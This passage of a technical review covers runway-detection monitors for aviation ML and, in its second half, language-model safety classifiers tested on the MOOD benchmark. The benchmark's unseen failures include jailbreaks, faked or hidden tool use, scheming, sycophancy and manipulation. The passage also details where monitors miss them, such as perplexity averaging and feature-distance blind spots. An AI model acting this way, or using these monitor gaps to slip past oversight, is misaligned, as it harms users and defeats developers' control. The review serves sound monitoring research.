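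The researchers counted a rectangle as correct if the area it shares with the true rectangle, divided by the total area the two cover, was at least 0.7. A rectangle of the right size but shifted sideways by a fifth of its width gets 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, so it counts as wrong, though it would pass at the usual threshold of 0.5. As with the networks fitted to a parabola, the model scope depends on the tolerance. The network is wrong about an image if it misses the runway or draws a rectangle that doesn't match any runway.

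The images come from LARD, a collection of synthetic landing views made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept the 7,868 of 12,212 training images that met their specified operating conditions. They trained the network on 6,410 of these, showing 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, showing five other runways, for validation. The ordinary test set has 2,212 images of 79 more runways, including some outside the specified conditions.

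### What each monitor checks

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Here the runway must have standard markings and be fully visible in clear daylight, and the aircraft must be inside a cone that leads down to the runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with limits on the angle of descent, the sideways angle, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The operating-condition monitor checks only the cone, because LARD does not record the weather, so it would accept an image taken in fog even though fog is outside the ODD.

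The OOD monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each property across the training images and set limits that cut off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property is beyond its limits, and it does not use the network at any stage.

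The output monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box whose boxes are fitted only to the network's correct detections on the training images. For each rectangle the network draws, the monitor checks whether the numbers in the layer just before the output fall inside those boxes.

Dario and colleagues argue that only a monitor that doesn't use the network should be called an OOD monitor. An alarm based on the network's internal features could mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one. By this rule, softmax scores and Mahalanobis distance belong with the output monitor, and researchers should always test them on the network's errors.

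### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Let f(x) be the network's answer for image x, y the true answer, and m(x) the monitor's decision, with 1 for reject and 0 for accept. Over n test images, the three measures are

safety gain = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n

residual hazard = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n

availability cost = (number of images with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n.

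Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor stops an error, and residual hazard is the share on which it lets one through. The two add up to the network's error rate. Availability cost is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a correct answer. Recall is the safety gain divided by the error rate, and precision is the safety gain divided by the share of images the monitor rejects.

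### Results on the ordinary test images

Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 20.2%, or about 447 of the 2,212 images. The paper also gives the network's recall as 0.781, which would mean a residual hazard of at least 21.9%, since each image contains one runway. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
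|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The three monitors improved safety by similar amounts, but the output monitor discarded less than half as many right answers as either of the others. If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of them would be errors, because that is the network's error rate. The OOD monitor did barely better than this, rejecting about 422 images and catching 91 errors, where random rejection would have caught about 85. The output monitor rejected about 234 images and caught 88 errors, where random rejection would have caught about 47.

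Using all three monitors cut the residual hazard roughly in half, to 10.5%. They rejected 40.8% of all images, including 31.1% of all images that the network was right about. Rejecting as many images at random would have lowered the hazard to about 12%. Dario and colleagues take the combined safety gain, which is not far below the sum of the separate gains, as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but the gains from random rejections would add up in much the same way.

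The OOD monitor contributed least to the combination. The other two monitors together left a hazard of 12.7%, and the network was wrong on 17.6% of the images they accepted. Adding the OOD monitor rejected another 13.1% of all images, but the network's error rate on these was also about 17.6%, so the monitor did no better than rejecting images at random. With all three monitors, the system would answer on 59% of images and be wrong on nearly 18% of those, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. The researchers acknowledge that the monitors discard too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system.

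The OOD monitor probably did poorly because its four properties describe the whole picture, while the network's task may depend on a small part of it. The test images may also differ from the training images in ways that do not affect the network. If the researchers excluded the lowest and highest 1% of training values for each property, the monitor should reject at most about 8% of images like those in the training set, but it rejected 19.1%.

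The network was also right about 78% of the images outside the cone, almost as often as inside it, so the operating-condition monitor was a poor error detector. Rejecting these images can still make sense, because the engineers have not established that the system is safe outside the cone. Hodge and colleagues assign the task of recognising when a system has left its ODD to OOD detection. In the runway test, however, the OOD monitor was a poor substitute for the operating-condition monitor, rejecting about 23% of the images outside the cone and 18% of those inside it.

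### Results on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths, producing 15 new test sets. They left out the operating-condition monitor because the corruptions did not change the flight data it uses. The table shows the results at the greatest strength.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | Output monitor: safety gain | Output monitor: availability cost |
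|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 28.4% | 43.3% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Here the OOD monitor caught far more errors than the output monitor. Under the heaviest noise, it caught every error, while the output monitor left a residual hazard of 76.9%. But it did so by rejecting every image, including the 18.4% that the network got right.

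Rejecting every image is sensible when the network gets four in five wrong. It is harder to justify under the lightest noise, where the network was right about 68% of the images and the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of them. Under the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected about 95% of the images, and the network was right about 70% of those. The monitor often detected that images were corrupted, but it could not identify which ones the network had got wrong. In each of the 15 test sets, the network's error rate on the rejected images was at most about one percentage point above its error rate on the whole set.

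The monitor also misses corruptions that hardly affect its four properties. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as for ordinary images.

Dario and colleagues say the output monitor fails because it depends on the network, so a corruption that disrupts the network also disrupts the numbers the monitor reads. The monitor's design suggests a second cause. It checks the numbers behind each rectangle, so it may have nothing to reject when noise hides the runway and the network draws no rectangle. Consistent with this, under the heaviest noise the output monitor rejected 46% of the network's right answers, all of which include a rectangle, but only 6% of its errors.

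The better monitor therefore depends on how often severe corruption occurs. If 1% of images had the heaviest noise and the rest were like the ordinary test set, about 24% of the OOD monitor's rejections would be detector errors, compared with 38% for the output monitor. The percentages would be equal if about one image in fifteen had the heaviest noise. The researchers expect such corruption to be fairly rare, so they accept a high rejection rate when it occurs. They recommend using an OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images and then an output monitor to judge the rest. The results on the corrupted images support this order, but on the ordinary images this OOD monitor would mostly have reduced availability.

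### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its latest final guidance on machine learning in 2024, as Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work together with one. The guidance is not yet binding, but it indicates what a company seeking approval should expect. It asks for a system that can

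- indicate how confident it is in each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty;
- monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both the range and the distribution of their parameters;
- monitor whether its outputs stay within specified limits on performance;
- monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level;
- record the results of this monitoring.

The second item covers both the operating-condition monitor and the OOD monitor. EASA says the network's performance "is guaranteed" within the ODD boundaries, but that guarantee can only apply to average performance. In the runway test, the network was wrong on 19.5% of the images that passed both input monitors, only slightly less than the 20.2% for all images. An applicant who monitored only the inputs would have learned little about which answers to trust, so the items on outputs and confidence matter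 more for catching errors.

In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a draft of Issue 03, which extends the guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Discarding right answers could be more harmful there, because there may be no pilot to take over. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) also suggested that regulators ask applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

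EASA is still preparing formal rules for AI in aviation. In response to the EU's AI Act, it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to public comments on these specifications, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

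### Checking for the features a landing network relies on

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) read EASA's guidance as also requiring a check on the network's internal picture of the situation. They propose a monitor that rejects an answer as "out of model scope" if the features the network normally relies on are missing.

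The network locates the four corners of the runway instead of drawing a rectangle around it. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. The network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, but large errors on some difficult images raised the mean to 4.4.

The network is a vision transformer that divides an image into 256 patches and computes 384 numbers for each. Valentin and colleagues approximated each list of numbers as a weighted sum of at most eight patterns from a learned set of 512. They then sorted the patterns into content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and style, such as the colours of a particular simulator. To do this they used the fact that their images came from four sources that look different. For each pattern, they calculated

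(standard deviation of its activation rate across the sources) / (mean activation rate).

A pattern that is active on 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches in the four sources has a ratio of 0.07. One that is active on 1%, 1%, 1% and 37% has a ratio of about 1.6. The researchers labelled the half of the patterns with the lower ratios as content, and estimated that the network's final layer relied on them for 82% of its output. But relying on content is not enough to make a network accurate. A second network, which was not pretrained on general images as the first was, had nearly the same share (80%) and a much larger median error of 3.2 pixels.

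The monitor combines the patterns in the formula

p = σ( b + Σ βⱼaⱼ ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0.

Here aⱼ is 1 if pattern j is active in a summary of the patches the network used and 0 otherwise. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the necessary features are present. With no active patterns, p is at most 0.5, and an active pattern never lowers it. A penalty on the size of the β values sets most of them to zero. In the example the researchers highlight, the monitor used only 34 of the 512 patterns. About 78% of those were content patterns, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

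This version had an AUROC of 0.96, but the test was easier than detecting errors. The researchers compared image crops that contained the runway with crops in which all four runway corners were outside the frame, so no correct answer was possible. They also fitted the monitor to labelled examples of both kinds, much like the oracles that Li and colleagues trained on ImageNet features. The result shows that the monitor can detect when the runway is missing, which could be useful because an earlier component crops the image around the runway and could choose the wrong area.

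The test did not measure whether the monitor can detect a misplaced corner on a visible runway, and it did not include noise or blur. The monitor may handle noise and blur better than the one Dario and colleagues tested, because it treats the absence of the chosen patterns as a reason to reject an image, but noise or blur could also activate the wrong patterns. Valentin and colleagues also warn that if all four image sources share some irrelevant property, such as clear skies, the method will label patterns that respond to it as content.

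## Safety classifiers for language models facing unseen kinds of failure

A monitor that looked for unusual inputs mostly discarded right answers on ordinary runway images. This approach, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, did better in a test with language models, where researchers added it to a safety classifier. A safety classifier is a network that estimates the probability that a conversation between a user and an AI assistant is unsafe. Developers run one alongside the assistant and block or review conversations that score above a threshold. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

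Safety training leaves similar gaps in the assistants themselves. According to *aiXamine* (2026), the chatbot Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one safety test and below 70 in three others.

### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

The MOOD benchmark (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), released in May 2026, measures how well monitors catch kinds of failure that were absent from their training data. Public safety classifiers have been trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a failure new to them, so the MOOD team trained its own classifiers on a restricted set of conversations, starting from public base models in the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The team then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set left out.

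| Failure | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Missing tools | Pretends to have done something its software tools could not do, or reports success after a tool failed |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool for something the user did not ask for, without saying so |
| Insecure code | Writes a program with a security flaw |
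| Scheming | Reasons in writing about how to pursue a hidden, harmful goal |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user far beyond ordinary encouragement |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards self-damaging behaviour |

To check that these failures were absent from training, the team had another language model judge which conversations matched a written description of each kind of failure. At least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set matched their description, compared with at most 7.8% of the classifier's training conversations, and most of those training matches were the judging model's mistakes. The descriptions do not mention the classifier's answers, so whether a conversation counts as "out-of-distribution" does not depend on whether the classifier fails on it.

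### Adding a measure of unfamiliarity to the classifier

The team tried four additions to the classifier:

- An ensemble of five classifiers, which uses the highest of their five scores.
- Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The team fine-tuned a model on safe conversations only, so that unusual conversations should have high perplexity.
- Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, measured in the classifier's features at the last token.
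- A general-purpose language model that rates how certain it is whether a conversation follows a list of rules.

For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | the tokens before xₜ) ).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

The raw scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the classifier's raw outputs were much smaller. The team combined them as

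combined score = classifier score + λ · OOD score.

It set the weight λ to the largest value that did not reduce the number of familiar failures caught, so it never used the unseen failures to choose λ. When it used both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, it first put them on a common scale and averaged them.

For each monitor, the team set the threshold so that 1% of safe conversations like those in training scored above it. A monitor that flagged conversations at random would therefore have a recall of 1%.

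### What the detectors caught

These are the recall figures for the classifier built on the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2.

| Failures | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
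| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The MOOD paper's main result is that the detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar failures. On the seven unseen kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The detectors helped mainly with jailbreaks and scheming, and the best combination still missed about three in five unseen failures.

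No method reached 20% on either kind of tool deception or on insecure code. The general-purpose model had the highest figure, 14.7% on hidden tool calls, when it rated how well conversations followed the rules. The classifier alone did worse than random flagging on missing tools and insecure code, and adding both detectors left both at or below 1%.

The gain also depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, used separately or together, added at most about 2 percentage points to the eight-row average. At a rate of 2%, they added between 4 and 12 points.

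A small classifier with added detectors can match a larger one while using less compute. With both detectors, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen classifier caught 29.9% of the unseen failures, compared with 28.5% for a 32-billion-weight classifier without them. The Gemma models did not show the same advantage. The 2-billion-weight Gemma classifier with both detectors caught 27.4%, less than the 9-billion and 27-billion versions caught alone. Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma classifier raised its recall by less than half a percentage point. The team suspects that this classifier was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size.

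### Why some detectors missed so much

The ensemble caught 29.5% of unseen failures on average, slightly fewer than the single Gemma classifier. Its five members gave highly correlated scores, so they tended to miss the same failures, as ensembles of image classifiers can. Taking the highest of five scores also raises the scores of safe conversations, so the threshold must be higher to keep false alarms at 1%.

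Mahalanobis distance can miss a failure because the classifier's features may not preserve every difference between conversations. The team plotted these features for the 32-billion-weight Qwen classifier. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along the same line, so measuring their distance from the training data did little to help detect them. Insecure code and tool deception lay farther from the line and showed the largest relative gains, but the absolute gains were small. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code, compared with a rise from 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks.

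However, the distance was more useful when it was computed from the features of the Gemma classifier whose errors it was meant to catch. Those features raised the eight-row average to 44.8%, while the base model's features raised it only to 39.4%, so fine-tuning did not simply make the features worse.

Perplexity has a different weakness: it averages over all the tokens, so a few very surprising ones barely raise it. Suppose a model gives each token in a 200-token conversation a probability of 0.5, so that the perplexity is 2. If two tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 2.13. If 60 tokens have a probability of 0.1, it rises to 3.24. Extreme flattery resembles the second case because it spreads surprising words throughout a reply. One of MOOD's tool conversations, in which a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, is closer to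 the first, because only the few tokens that matter are surprising.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a strong version of this for transformers with common ways of encoding position. If such a model copies some sequence with certainty about every bit, however long the sequence becomes, there must be other sequences that it copies wrongly even though their perplexity approaches 1, the lowest possible value. This happens because the model represents a long sequence of zeros and the same sequence with a final 1 almost identically, so it predicts another zero at the end. That one error hardly changes the perplexity, which is based on an average over thousands of tokens. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend in a small transformer and, with more noise, in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights.

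High perplexity is not a reliable sign of a problem. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the example with the highest perplexity was a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an odd place, while a repetitive passage had one of the lowest. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between the perplexity of generated texts and their factual accuracy.

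Perplexity has also been unreliable for identifying where a text came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested a model trained to summarise one collection of news articles and found that perplexity was lower on a different news collection than on the original one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one alternative, which is to compare a text's likelihood under a pretrained model and under its fine-tuned version. Like the density ratios used for images, this discounts text that is likely under both models or unlikely under both.

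### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD also includes safe conversations translated into Swahili. The Gemma classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised that to 98.4%, while adding perplexity instead raised it to 10.9%. Perplexity provided about 5 of the 8 points gained on unseen failures, with far fewer false alarms on these conversations.

Like the brightened cat, the Swahili conversations are out-of-distribution inputs that the classifier gets right. The insecure programs are also out-of-distribution, but the classifier gets them all wrong. The version with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of the Swahili conversations and only 1.8% of the insecure programs. Flagging unfamiliar inputs therefore did not separate the classifier's errors from its correct answers, even though it raised recall on average.

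The 1% false alarm rate applies only to safe conversations like those in training. If one in a hundred of a service's safe conversations were in Swahili, the overall false alarm rate would roughly double to 2%.

The team then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data it used to compute the distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and the average recall stayed at 44.8%. This repair needed only a few examples, but someone first had to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations were harmless. Other kinds of harmless but unfamiliar conversation may each need their own examples. MOOD does not test unsafe conversations in Swahili, which the adjusted detector might also treat as familiar.

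### What "training distribution" means for a model trained on the web

Swahili, insecure code and flattery are all common on the web, so the base models behind these classifiers probably trained on examples of each. The MOOD conversations are new only relative to the smaller fine-tuning dataset.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage of training. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under the data used in that stage. For example, a programming request in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining but unfamiliar from the later stage in which the model learned to follow instructions. The model may then fail to do what the user asked even though it has the necessary knowledge. Developers often do not disclose their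 pretraining data, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether an input was familiar from pretraining.

This definition is more precise than one that refers to a single training distribution, but it also makes it easier to explain a failure afterwards by searching for whichever stage makes the input look unfamiliar. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, avoids this by choosing a reference set in advance, such as non-toxic conversations, and calling other inputs OOD relative to it, whatever the model saw in pretraining. Others control the training data completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on simple stories with almost no spelling mistakes, which makes text with typos unfamiliar at every stage. The problem extends to models that handle images as well as text. *OODBench* (2026) argues that their training data cover such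 an open-ended range of categories that nobody can verify which ones are missing.

MOOD's restricted training set makes the experiment clear, but commercial classifiers train on many more kinds of failure. To test whether this variety would be enough to catch unseen kinds, the team trained Gemma classifiers on six of the seven kinds missing from the original training set and tested them on the seventh. The classifiers with 9 billion weights had an average recall of 51.8%, well above the 39.2% from adding both detectors to the original classifier. Recall on scheming reached 81.6%.

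Some of that gain comes from similarities between the test sets, especially the two kinds of tool deception. To allow for this, the team trained six classifiers, each on one additional kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Together they caught 58.4% of the scheming conversations, so training a single classifier on all six kinds helped considerably there. But they caught 68.6% of jailbreaks, while the single classifier caught 61.2%. The comparison favours the separate classifiers, since each could have its own 1% of false alarms. The team concluded that training on more kinds of failure helps with some failures but not reliably. Even the classifier trained on all six kinds caught only 1.9% of the insecure code.

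### Monitors that learn only from safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical*, which came out three months before MOOD, for using unfamiliarity to replace a safety classifier rather than add to one. Their detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags prompts whose nearest neighbours do not fit the same pattern. One version had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on six collections of toxic or hateful text. On prompts designed to get harmful answers, its AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.96 across collections.

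Part of the success may come from the choice of safe examples. For each test, Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful prompts from the benchmark and the safe ones from their own collection, so a detector could score well by noticing differences in style or source. They report an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages after training only on English, but a detector that flagged all non-English text would also do well in the other 13. The test does not measure how often the detector would flag harmless text in those languages, which MOOD tested with Swahili conversations.

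Harmful text can also look more typical than harmless text. Saghir used nine features of a small language model to measure how far texts were from a harmless reference set. On a collection of hateful and ordinary tweets, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444, so it tended to rank hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones. A classifier trained on the same features with labels reached 0.644, so the features contained useful information.

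The hateful tweets were less spread out than the ordinary ones, much like the house numbers that density models rated as more familiar than photographs. The hateful tweets were farther from the reference on average, but their tight spread outweighed this. For example, if harmless texts follow N(0,1) and harmful texts all lie very close to 0.5, about 62% of the harmless texts are farther from 0 than the harmful ones, so using distance from 0 to detect harmful texts gives an AUROC of only 0.38.

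Saghir found the same reversal with toxic comments and irony, but not with jailbreaks or spam. He also found that text length can make a detector look better than it is. The performance of one existing score, adapted to detect spam, fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length. This problem is less likely to affect MOOD, because its test and training conversations overlap considerably in length and reading difficulty.

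A larger study reproduces the Swahili problem on six models. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026), Chen, Kur and colleagues grouped the models' internal features for safe text into clusters and scored new text by its distance from the nearest cluster. The AUROC for detecting unsafe text was between 0.76 and 0.94. When they added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, it fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 and was worse than guessing on three of the six models.

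New harmless text and unsafe text mostly fell into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues could adjust the scores in each cluster separately. Using labels for 1% of the unsafe text and 1% of the new harmless text, they raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. The labelled examples came from the same kinds of text as the test examples. The adjustment can therefore correct a detector once people have identified a new kind of text, but the experiment does not measure how well the adjustment works on kinds they have not yet found.
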